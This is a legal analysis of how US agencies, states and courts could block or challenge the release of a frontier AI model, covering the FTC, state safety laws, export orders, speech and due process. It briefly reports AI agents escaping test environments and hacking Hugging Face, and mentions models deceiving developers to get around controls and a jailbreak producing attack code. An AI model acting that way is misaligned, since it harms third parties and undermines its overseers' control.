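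If a company won't settle, the FTC can bring an administrative case or ask a federal court for an injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. For decades it also used section 13(b) to get money back for customers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not let judges order a company to repay customers or give up its profits. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay $1.27 billion.

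The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route. It must first win an administrative case, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can collect fines of more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an existing order or certain rules, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises without paying a fine, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement.

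### The 2026 investigation

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 after AI agents acted outside their test environments, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In one incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the inquiry reportedly also covers METR, which evaluates models.

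On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, Curi reported. Investigators could compare what the companies told customers with the companies' own records, which is how a deception case usually begins. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

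In the latest publicly known step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its stock market listing to investors that day and had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

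That warning suggests how an investigation can influence a developer long before any court rules. The FTC hasn't publicly accused either company of a violation, but executives who expect to testify under oath about their safeguards have good reason to reconsider a bad test result before they approve a launch.

### Could the FTC act before a release?

On paper, the FTC could act before a model causes harm. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and the unfairness test includes injury that is likely but hasn't happened yet. A deception case could start even earlier if the developer misleadingly advertised its safeguards before launch.

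If a court found the advertising deceptive, it would order the developer to stop making the claim. The developer could delete a sentence from its website, perhaps add a warning about the jailbreak, and still launch on schedule. Only an unfairness case would target the release itself. To win one, the FTC would have to convince a judge that a product nobody had used was likely to cause serious injury, and explain why the chair's reasoning in Rytr didn't apply. It would also face the major questions doctrine if it claimed a general power to decide which models were safe enough to sell.

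### Why product regulators rarely reach a general-purpose model

Some federal agencies can keep a dangerous product off the market, but their power depends on what the product is for. Developers of general-purpose models mostly let their customers decide that.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA judges what a product is for by looking at evidence such as labels and advertising. Higher-risk devices generally need the FDA's approval or clearance before sale. If a device is likely to cause serious harm or death, the agency can order the company to stop distributing it and, after giving the company a chance to be heard, order a recall.

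Suppose a company builds a tool for reading chest scans on top of a frontier model, and tests show that the model reports tumors that aren't there. The FDA could refuse to clear the tool or have it recalled. The model's developer could still sell the model to law firms, programmers and everyone else, as long as it didn't market the model for diagnosis. The FDA also requires makers of many internet-connected devices to plan for security flaws, but that requirement protects the devices from attack and doesn't stop a model from attacking something else.

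Cars need no federal approval before sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect, including one in software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA investigated the cars' Autopilot driver-assistance system, and fixed them with a software update over the internet.

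If a carmaker used a frontier model to steer its cars and the cars ran stop signs, NHTSA could make the carmaker fix every affected car, but it couldn't recall the same model from offices. Neither NHTSA nor the FDA has an obvious way to use a finding that a general-purpose model writes code for cyberattacks, because writing code is neither a driving function nor a medical use.

### Three state laws on frontier models

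California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress. Their laws use nearly the same definitions and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties and the fines apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
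| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None for most duties |
| Published by the developer | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Filed with the state | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
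| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent danger |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

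The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is too dangerous and what it does about the danger. The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires a large developer to summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators when it launches a model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes similar duties in California. These laws fill a gap in the FTC's power by requiring developers to make enforceable statements when they might otherwise say nothing.

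A failed test would rarely trigger a duty to report. New York's definition of an incident covers harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Illinois is the only state that requires audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers run a trial audit beforehand to find problems. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed the law and its own procedures, so a developer could pass with a dangerous model if it had documented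 the danger properly.

#### Does any of them forbid a dangerous release?

None of the three final laws forbids developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. She signed the amended text in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

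California's SB 1047 would also have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California Assembly analysis describes the later SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach".

New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from deploying a model without a current disclosure statement. This is a registration requirement under which the developer must state who owns it and whom to contact, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for violations. A developer that files the statement and pays its share of the costs can release a model that has failed every safety test.

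All the same, each law lets the state attorney general seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own framework. If the framework says the company won't release a model whose safeguards testers can bypass, releasing one could lead to a fine. But the developer can rewrite its framework, and New York and Illinois give it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons, so it could lower its standard and release the model weeks before disclosing the change.

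### Can the federal government displace the state laws?

Congress can override state AI laws because the Constitution makes federal statutes superior to state law. It has considered doing so but has not passed a statute that displaces these three laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws.

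President Trump has meanwhile tried to pressure the states. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, for the same reason it can't bind a private company on its own. A federal agency can sometimes displace state law with a binding regulation, but only if Congress has given it that power.

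The task force therefore needs a legal argument that doesn't depend on the order. It might argue that the state laws conflict with an existing federal statute or burden trade between states. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's law may survive the second argument more easily than California's, because New York's applies only to models with some connection to the state. California's law still has a decent chance, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

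The December order also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The FTC took comments on a "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy" until the end of July 2026, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026). A policy statement is a guideline, so it can't override a statute. It would also be a poor fit for these three laws, which mainly require companies to publish information about their models, not to alter the models' answers.

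Illinois enacted its law in July despite strong opposition from the administration, Levi and colleagues note. Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. New York and Illinois each let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has accepted, though Illinois would also expect that standard to require audits.

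### The FTC and California in the ten-day case

If the ten days begin on December 5, 2026, the FTC should start by reading everything the developer has said about its safeguards. If the jailbreak disproves a specific claim, the agency would have a deception case before launch. The FTC could privately show the developer the evidence and set a deadline before December 15 for correcting the claim.

A civil investigative demand would probably arrive too late to help. The developer normally has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, which would take the dispute to December 25. The agency could set a shorter deadline for documents, but it would need a court order if the developer refused.

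The FTC could immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order and file the attack code under seal. It could realistically get a narrow order against the false claim. To block the launch, it would have to argue unfairness, and the engineers' three objections would all bear on whether injury was likely. If the agency won an order before filing its full complaint, it would generally have 20 days to file the complaint. It could not obtain a fine for this first violation of Section 5.

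California's law is the only one of the three state laws in force on December 15. If the developer is large enough, it must publish a report on the new model by launch, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The jailbreak may not belong in that summary, because the law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who asks for attack code and then uses it himself arguably provides that oversight.

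The law excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI foundation model. The engineers' claim that other models can write similar code would therefore not be enough on its own for this exclusion.

California's attorney general would have a better case if the report made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or if the launch broke the developer's own framework. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, so doing both might cost the developer $2 million, at most 0.4% of its annual revenue. The attorney general could also sue under the state's general unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices even when a company has only proposed them. A judge might then delay the launch until the developer corrected its report, which could take just an afternoon.

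The developer has no incident to report yet. If an attacker used the model after launch and caused a catastrophe that met the law's definition, the company would have 15 days from discovering it to tell California. If more people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. If the company postponed the launch until January, New York and Illinois would give it 72 hours to make the report for which California allows 15 days.

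## Challenging a government order: review, speech and due process

A developer that receives an order to hold back a model can obey, negotiate or ask a federal judge to stop the order. Its customers can also sue, as one of Anthropic's did in June 2026, while the Commerce Department's export order was keeping Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

### Filing the suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. It relied on Fable 5 to build and run its platform. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly. Legion sued in Washington, D.C., on June 23, eleven days after the order. It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The defendants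 included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Anthropic was negotiating with officials at the time and did not join the suit.

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can repair. A developer that receives an order has standing almost automatically. A customer's standing is harder to show, because the customer is complaining about something another company did. Legion, an Anthropic customer, said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion could also show that the government caused its loss, since Anthropic switched the model off under threat of criminal penalties and clearly wanted to restore it. The social media users in *Murthy*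 failed to show that the government caused their injuries.

Under the APA, the agency must also have taken final action. The Supreme Court explained in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. A signed letter that threatens prosecution easily qualifies, and something much less formal can too. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Defense Secretary Hegseth's social media post as final action. She reasoned that it didn't matter that he had no authority to issue such a broad order, because an agency could otherwise escape review by exceeding its powers.

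But the judge rejected one of Anthropic's claims against five agencies, including Commerce, because the record didn't show that they had finished deciding whether to drop its products. A Commerce official who tells a developer that the department is "still considering" a license requirement may therefore delay a launch without giving the developer anything to challenge.

### What export law takes away

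In an ordinary Administrative Procedure Act (APA) case, a judge sets aside an agency's action if it exceeds the statute, skips a required procedure, violates the Constitution or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An action is arbitrary if the agency ignored important evidence or its explanation doesn't fit the facts. The judge looks at the record the agency had when it decided, so government lawyers can't justify a weak decision with better reasons later. After a model fails a safety test, the record should contain the test report, the developer's answer and an explanation of why a smaller restriction wouldn't work.

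Most of this does not apply to export orders. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 4821* (2024) exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the APA's rules on public comment, sanctions and judicial review, with two exceptions, one of which requires Commerce to hold a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. The export law of 1979 had a similar exemption, and no other major export statute did, according to the National Academies.

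Legion alleged that the order violated the export act, the emergency powers act and the APA. The APA claim would almost certainly have failed, because the D.C. Circuit had already enforced the APA exemption and its decisions bind the court where Legion filed.

Commerce barred a Chinese textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang from receiving American exports because it concluded that the company used forced labor. The company argued that the act allowed this penalty for threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, but not for human rights abuses. *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022) held that the company could bring only an *ultra vires* claim, which alleges that an agency acted outside its powers. To win, a challenger must show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute. The error must go beyond an ordinary misreading of the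 law and be so extreme that the agency had practically no jurisdiction to act.

Katsas repeated an earlier court's description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and the Supreme Court used the same phrase in 2025. The textile company lost. The export act lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it, and the court thought this covered action over human rights.

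This makes a good legal argument much less likely to succeed. A judge might agree that using a model over the internet is not an export and still rule for Commerce, because the department's reading was not wrong enough to overturn. The developer would cite *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but the Court based that decision on the APA's judicial review provisions, which do not apply to actions under the export act.

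An *ultra vires* claim looks stronger against one of the June order's two legal grounds, section 4817 on emerging technologies. That section's interagency process and exception for informational materials look like the clear limits such a claim needs, though Commerce could rely on its power to take "any other action". The other ground, on military intelligence, comes from a Commerce regulation, and Katsas doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* by breaking its own rules. A judge might therefore never decide whether a worldwide ban concerns "specific exports".

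A challenger has two ways around the APA exemption. It can bring constitutional claims, which courts assume Congress meant to allow unless a statute clearly says otherwise. It can also argue that stopping a sale to Americans is not a function under an export law, so the APA still applies. The second argument would be hard to make against a letter whose text restricts only foreigners, but evidence that officials wanted the model off the American market would help.

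The developer would have a better chance to contest the meaning of "export" if it defied the order and the government prosecuted, though few executives will risk prison to get a ruling. Prosecutors would have to prove that the developer had exported something, and the judge would have to decide what the word means.

### Why speed decides most cases

A full lawsuit takes months, so the most important ruling is usually on whether to grant a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, either of which can block the government's order while the case continues. To get either one, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it.

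Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon show how long a court challenge can take. In California, the company waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction and more than five months for a final ruling. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to deny the company's emergency motion and more than six months to decide the case, even on a faster schedule than usual. By comparison, Commerce's export order lasted 18 days.

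Legion argued that its harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company can't recover ground it loses in such a fast-moving industry. Courts normally don't treat lost money as irreparable, because a defendant can pay it back. But the federal government is usually immune from damages claims over an unlawful order, and some judges take that into account. Irreparable harm is easier to show in constitutional claims, since many courts treat the loss of a constitutional right as irreparable in itself.

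Courts usually decide security cases on the balance of hardships. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A developer challenging a release ban would likely face the same comparison. It could respond that delay also harms the public. For example, the June order cut off AISI, the British testing institute, while it was evaluating the two models.

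### How far judges defer on security

Judges defer most readily to officials' predictions, because nobody can prove in advance what hackers would do with a new model, and a judge who guesses wrong may not be able to repair the damage. In *Changji Esquel*, the D.C. Circuit gave officials extra deference even on the meaning of a statute, because the statute concerned security and foreign policy.

Officials need evidence even when courts defer to them. Lin gave no weight to the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, because nothing in the record supported it. The government's lawyers then argued that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military couldn't evaluate them like hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. Judge Neomi Rao seemed more receptive to this argument at the D.C. Circuit's hearing, calling the technology "a fundamental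 black box", Bloomberg Government reported. The difficulty is real, but it applies to every frontier model, so if it were enough to justify an order, officials could restrict any frontier developer they chose.

A failed test gives judges better grounds for deferring to the government. Officials could file the working attack code under seal, with a sworn statement from the testers explaining it. The judge could accept the testers' view of the danger and still ask why the ban covers unrelated uses, such as recipes and contract drafting. Judges know little about hacking, but they regularly decide whether a restriction goes further than its stated reason justifies.

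### When the government withdraws the order

Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both Anthropic models on June 30, a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped its case, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Her firm represented Legion throughout the case, and its analysis of the June order is generally critical of Commerce.

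Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case becomes moot when the court can no longer provide a remedy. Once Fable 5 was back on sale, a ruling could not have given Legion any more access than it already had.

The suits over TikTok and WeChat ended in a similar way. President Trump issued orders against both Chinese-owned apps on August 6, 2020, and courts blocked them with preliminary injunctions. The Biden administration asked to pause the litigation in February 2021 and revoked the orders on June 9. The plaintiffs then dropped their cases as moot in July and August, according to Thompson Hine. Unlike Legion, though, these suits produced early rulings. Just before the WeChat ban was due to start, a group of users persuaded a judge that it raised serious free speech questions.

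If Legion had wanted to continue, it could have invoked the voluntary cessation rule. Under that rule, a defendant can't normally end a case by stopping its conduct if it remains free to start again, and Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the license requirement back. Courts have disagreed about how strictly to apply the rule to the government. Pitman (2023), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, presumed that officials act in good faith and dismissed a suit over the State Department's former export controls on files for 3-D printed guns. But the State Department had moved those controls to Commerce through a formal rule published before the plaintiffs sued, and Lutnick's letter was much easier to reverse. Then, in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the government must meet the same demanding standard as a private defendant. It let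 a man's case continue even though the FBI had taken him off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back on it based on the information it then had.

A separate exception covers disputes that end before a court can resolve them and are likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. A developer that releases several models a year could use this exception more easily than Legion, which would have had to predict that officials would again ban a model it depended on.

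### What a winning plaintiff gets

A judge can stop an unlawful order in two main ways. Vacatur cancels the order, so it no longer applies to anyone. An injunction bars officials from certain actions, and the judge can hold them in contempt if they disobey.

The difference has mattered more since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who aren't part of the lawsuit. The case arose from President Trump's order on birthright citizenship. Judges can still give the plaintiffs complete relief, and people in the same position can sometimes join in a class action. The Court left open whether the APA lets judges vacate an agency's action for everyone.

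The export act excludes the APA provisions that let courts "set aside" agency action, so Legion's request to vacate the June export order was doubtful from the start. An injunction for Legion could have stopped Commerce from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion, but the ban would have continued for other customers. A lawsuit by Anthropic, the company that negotiates with officials, would have helped the public most, because an injunction for Anthropic would have let it serve everyone.

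Even under the APA, a judge may leave a defective order in force and send it back to the agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the choice depends on how serious the errors are and how much disruption cancelling the order (vacatur) would cause. An appeals court once left a faulty environmental decision in place partly because cancelling it could have caused blackouts. Officials who had skipped a step before restricting a dangerous model would ask for the same treatment and might well get it. Lin refused to allow it because Hegseth had broken the substance of the law and the government hadn't shown that vacatur would do any harm. She also granted an injunction, since vacatur alone would not have stopped agencies from following Trump's directive or retaliating in some other way.

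### Is a release ban a restraint on speech?

A developer's most ambitious argument is that releasing a model is speech protected by the First Amendment. If a court agrees, the government needs a much better reason to stop the release than it would need to stop the sale of a machine.

#### Code, weights and answers

In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. A district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech, and a federal appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules, so the decision never became binding precedent. The panel's opinion also concerned source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas.

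Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which people cannot read in the same way. They think it probably also protects what people write with a model's help, although the model itself has no speech rights. On this view, a speech claim against an order blocking release of the weights would be weaker than one against an order that stopped a novelist or a lawyer from using the model.

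Free speech groups and others disagree about where the developer's own expression ends. In *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), filed in Anthropic's California case, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other groups argued that Anthropic's people had "shaped" Claude's expression through its training and safeguards. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said social media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts, even if software carries out the choices.

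*Moody* helps a developer whose model reflects deliberate decisions about what to say and what to refuse. But Justice Barrett asked in her concurrence whether a person has made an expressive choice if the company leaves the judgment to an AI model. Attack code that a model produces only after a jailbreak is especially hard to call the developer's expression, because the developer tried to prevent it.

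#### Function instead of expression

The government would argue that it is regulating what a model does. An exploit can open a hospital's network whether or not anyone reads the code. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at the unlocking.

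A court that took this approach would probably use intermediate scrutiny. The government would need an important goal unrelated to suppressing ideas, and its order could not burden much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and unanimously upheld the law. The justices focused on China's possible access to data about 170 million American users and gave weight to the government's judgment about security.

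TikTok v. Garland would give officials limited help in defending a Commerce Department letter to an American developer. The developer would not be under a foreign adversary's control, as TikTok's owner was, and Congress has not passed a law specifically about it, as it did for TikTok. The Court also stressed that its decision was narrow.

The developer would reply that an order against "dangerous code" singles out speech by its content, which normally calls for a stricter test. That argument is strong if the order also covers articles and explanations about security flaws, but weaker if it covers only working exploits. Most judges would probably care more about the order's scope than about whether weights are speech. A ban on the whole model stops millions of ordinary answers to prevent a few dangerous ones, and even under the more lenient test, a court would ask whether a filter would have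 been enough.

#### Stopping speech in advance

Courts are especially reluctant to approve prior restraints, but a judge approved one in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had worked from public sources and interviews, but the judge found that publication could cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. Within months, a newspaper printed much the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the injunction.

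Both sides could use that history. Officials would argue that some technical knowledge is dangerous enough to restrain, although working attack code is far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb. The developer would point to the newspaper, because a restraint is hard to justify once the information is available elsewhere. A finding that other models can write the same exploit would therefore weaken the government's case on both speech and security.

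Mark and Scher distinguish this kind of ban from an administrative prior restraint, such as a licensing system for model releases. They think courts would allow an administrative restraint with proper safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly and go to court to defend a ban, and the judge had to rule promptly. The June letter instead left Anthropic to apply for a license under a presumption of refusal. If a court treated a model's release as speech, that process would be very hard to defend.

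Courts can leave the speech question unanswered for years, as they did in the gun-file litigation. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed that it might have broken export law by posting its files online, and the company took them down. An appeals court refused an injunction in 2016 without deciding whether the files were protected speech. It reasoned that the company could publish later if it won, but nobody could recall the files once they were online. The company settled in 2018, sued the department again in 2020, and lost in 2023 because the case was moot. A judge could apply the 2016 reasoning directly to a developer that wants to publish its model's weights. The reasoning fits a model offered as an online service less well, because the developer can switch the service off.

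### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally requires the government to tell a company what it has done wrong and hear its side before taking away its property or liberty. To decide how much procedure is required, courts weigh what the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is without more procedure, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government. These requirements apply to decisions about particular companies, so a general rule that covers every developer needs no individual hearings.

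The developer must first show that it has a protected interest. Anthropic did this in California by showing that the government had both damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. A release ban affects more familiar interests, namely the developer's ownership of its model and its contracts to sell access to it. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company, which the president had ordered to sell its wind farms near a naval site, should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Mark and Scher advise that if Congress creates a licensing system, it should define what a developer is entitled to and when that right begins.

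Customers have a much weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off funding to their nursing home, even though they would have to move. A company like Legion would also have no right to a hearing, because the government acted against its supplier.

According to Lin's account of the D.C. Circuit's 2026 opinion in the Hesai case, written by Judge Garcia, the government must disclose the unclassified material behind a proposed security label and let the company respond, at least in writing. Hesai won but stayed on the list because the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

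In a real emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. The classic case is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), in which the Supreme Court let city inspectors destroy rotten poultry without one because the owner could sue afterwards. Officials can also freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, since the group would otherwise move it.

Lin saw no such emergency over Claude, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that the need for speed justified giving notice after the exclusion. Bot Mutiny reported that the court also held any breach of the statute's own notice rules to be harmless, because Anthropic later saw the Pentagon's material, responded and failed to change Hegseth's mind. That reasoning gives officials little incentive to follow the rules on time, since a company that loses after a late hearing will always have trouble proving that an earlier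 one would have helped.

A launch date justifies urgency better than a contract dispute does, but it doesn't justify every procedural shortcut. Officials who have known about a jailbreak for a week can't easily explain why they gave the company only 90 minutes. Secrecy is also a weak justification when the evidence came from the company's own model.

### The lawsuit in the ten-day case

Suppose Commerce copies the June letter and sends it to the developer on Monday, December 7, eight days before the launch. The developer could sue the next day and ask for a temporary restraining order, and a judge could hear both sides by the end of the week. The same claims would look quite different if Commerce instead sent a narrower letter that covered only working attack code for foreign users whose identity the developer hadn't checked.

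| The developer's claim | Against a copy of the June letter | Against the narrower letter |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was arbitrary under the APA | Barred, if the letter is a function under the export act | Barred |
| Commerce exceeded the export act | Reasonable on section 4817, but the standard is very hard to meet | Weak |
| The order restrains speech | Fairly strong, because it blocks harmless answers | Much weaker, because it covers only working attack tools |
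| The developer had no notice or hearing | Strong if officials gave it only hours to comply | Weak if they shared the evidence and allowed two days for a reply |

The judge would then have to compare the harms. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps customers if it waited, and would probably never recover that money from the government. Commerce would say that a few weeks' delay is a minor harm, and that nobody can take back attack code once a criminal has it. The developer could offer to launch with the most dangerous cyber functions switched off, which would make a complete ban look excessive.

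That offer would give the judge an easy compromise, which is to block the broad letter except where it covers attack code and let the developer sell everything else on December 15. This seems more likely than a ruling that allows the sale of the whole model, because few judges would want to overrule government testers on the danger after an afternoon's hearing. The developer would probably lose a challenge to the narrower letter at this stage.

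Either side could appeal, but the developer might repair the safeguard first. If the model then passed a retest and Commerce withdrew its letter, the government would ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. To avoid dismissal, the developer would have to argue that Commerce could do the same thing to its next model.

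## What a statute allowing the government to block a release would need

Congress could end most of these arguments by passing a law that expressly lets an agency block a release. One clear sentence would probably satisfy the major questions doctrine. A workable law would also have to specify who tests the model, what counts as failing, how long the developer must wait and what it can do if the testers are wrong. Congress has answered similar questions for medicines, and the European Union has answered some of them for AI.

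### Drug approval and the EU AI Act

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company has to show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

The history of the drug law shows why the deadline matters. Under the original 1938 version, an application normally took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought a company had too little evidence that its sedative, thalidomide, was safe. She delayed the drug by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that an application no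 longer took effect just because the FDA had failed to object. But a company may still begin a human trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA puts the trial on hold.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Daniel Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against regulating AI the way the government approves drugs. Lyons says that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a language model can respond to a nearly infinite range of inputs in ways its developers can't predict. This is a good reason not to make developers prove that a model is safe in general. It is a weaker objection to a law that applies only if a model did one specific dangerous thing, because testers can demonstrate that.

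The EU doesn't approve general-purpose models before sale. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is following the rules or to investigate a serious risk, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The article uses the word "request", but a developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

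Under the act's 2024 timetable, these powers began to apply on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and did not change that date. Article 93 has applied for only four months, so it is more useful as an example of how to design such powers than as evidence of how well they work.

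American drafters could borrow the Commission's right of access, but they would need a tighter standard for stopping a model. Article 93 allows a recall where it is "necessary and appropriate", and an American court that treated a release as speech would require a much stronger justification. The EU system also deals mainly with models already on the market, which is too late to stop a model whose weights have been published.

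### The proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would ban the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer took part in an Energy Department testing program and handed over code, training data and weights on request. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to block a model because of its results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test.

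The bill is mainly a way to gather evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

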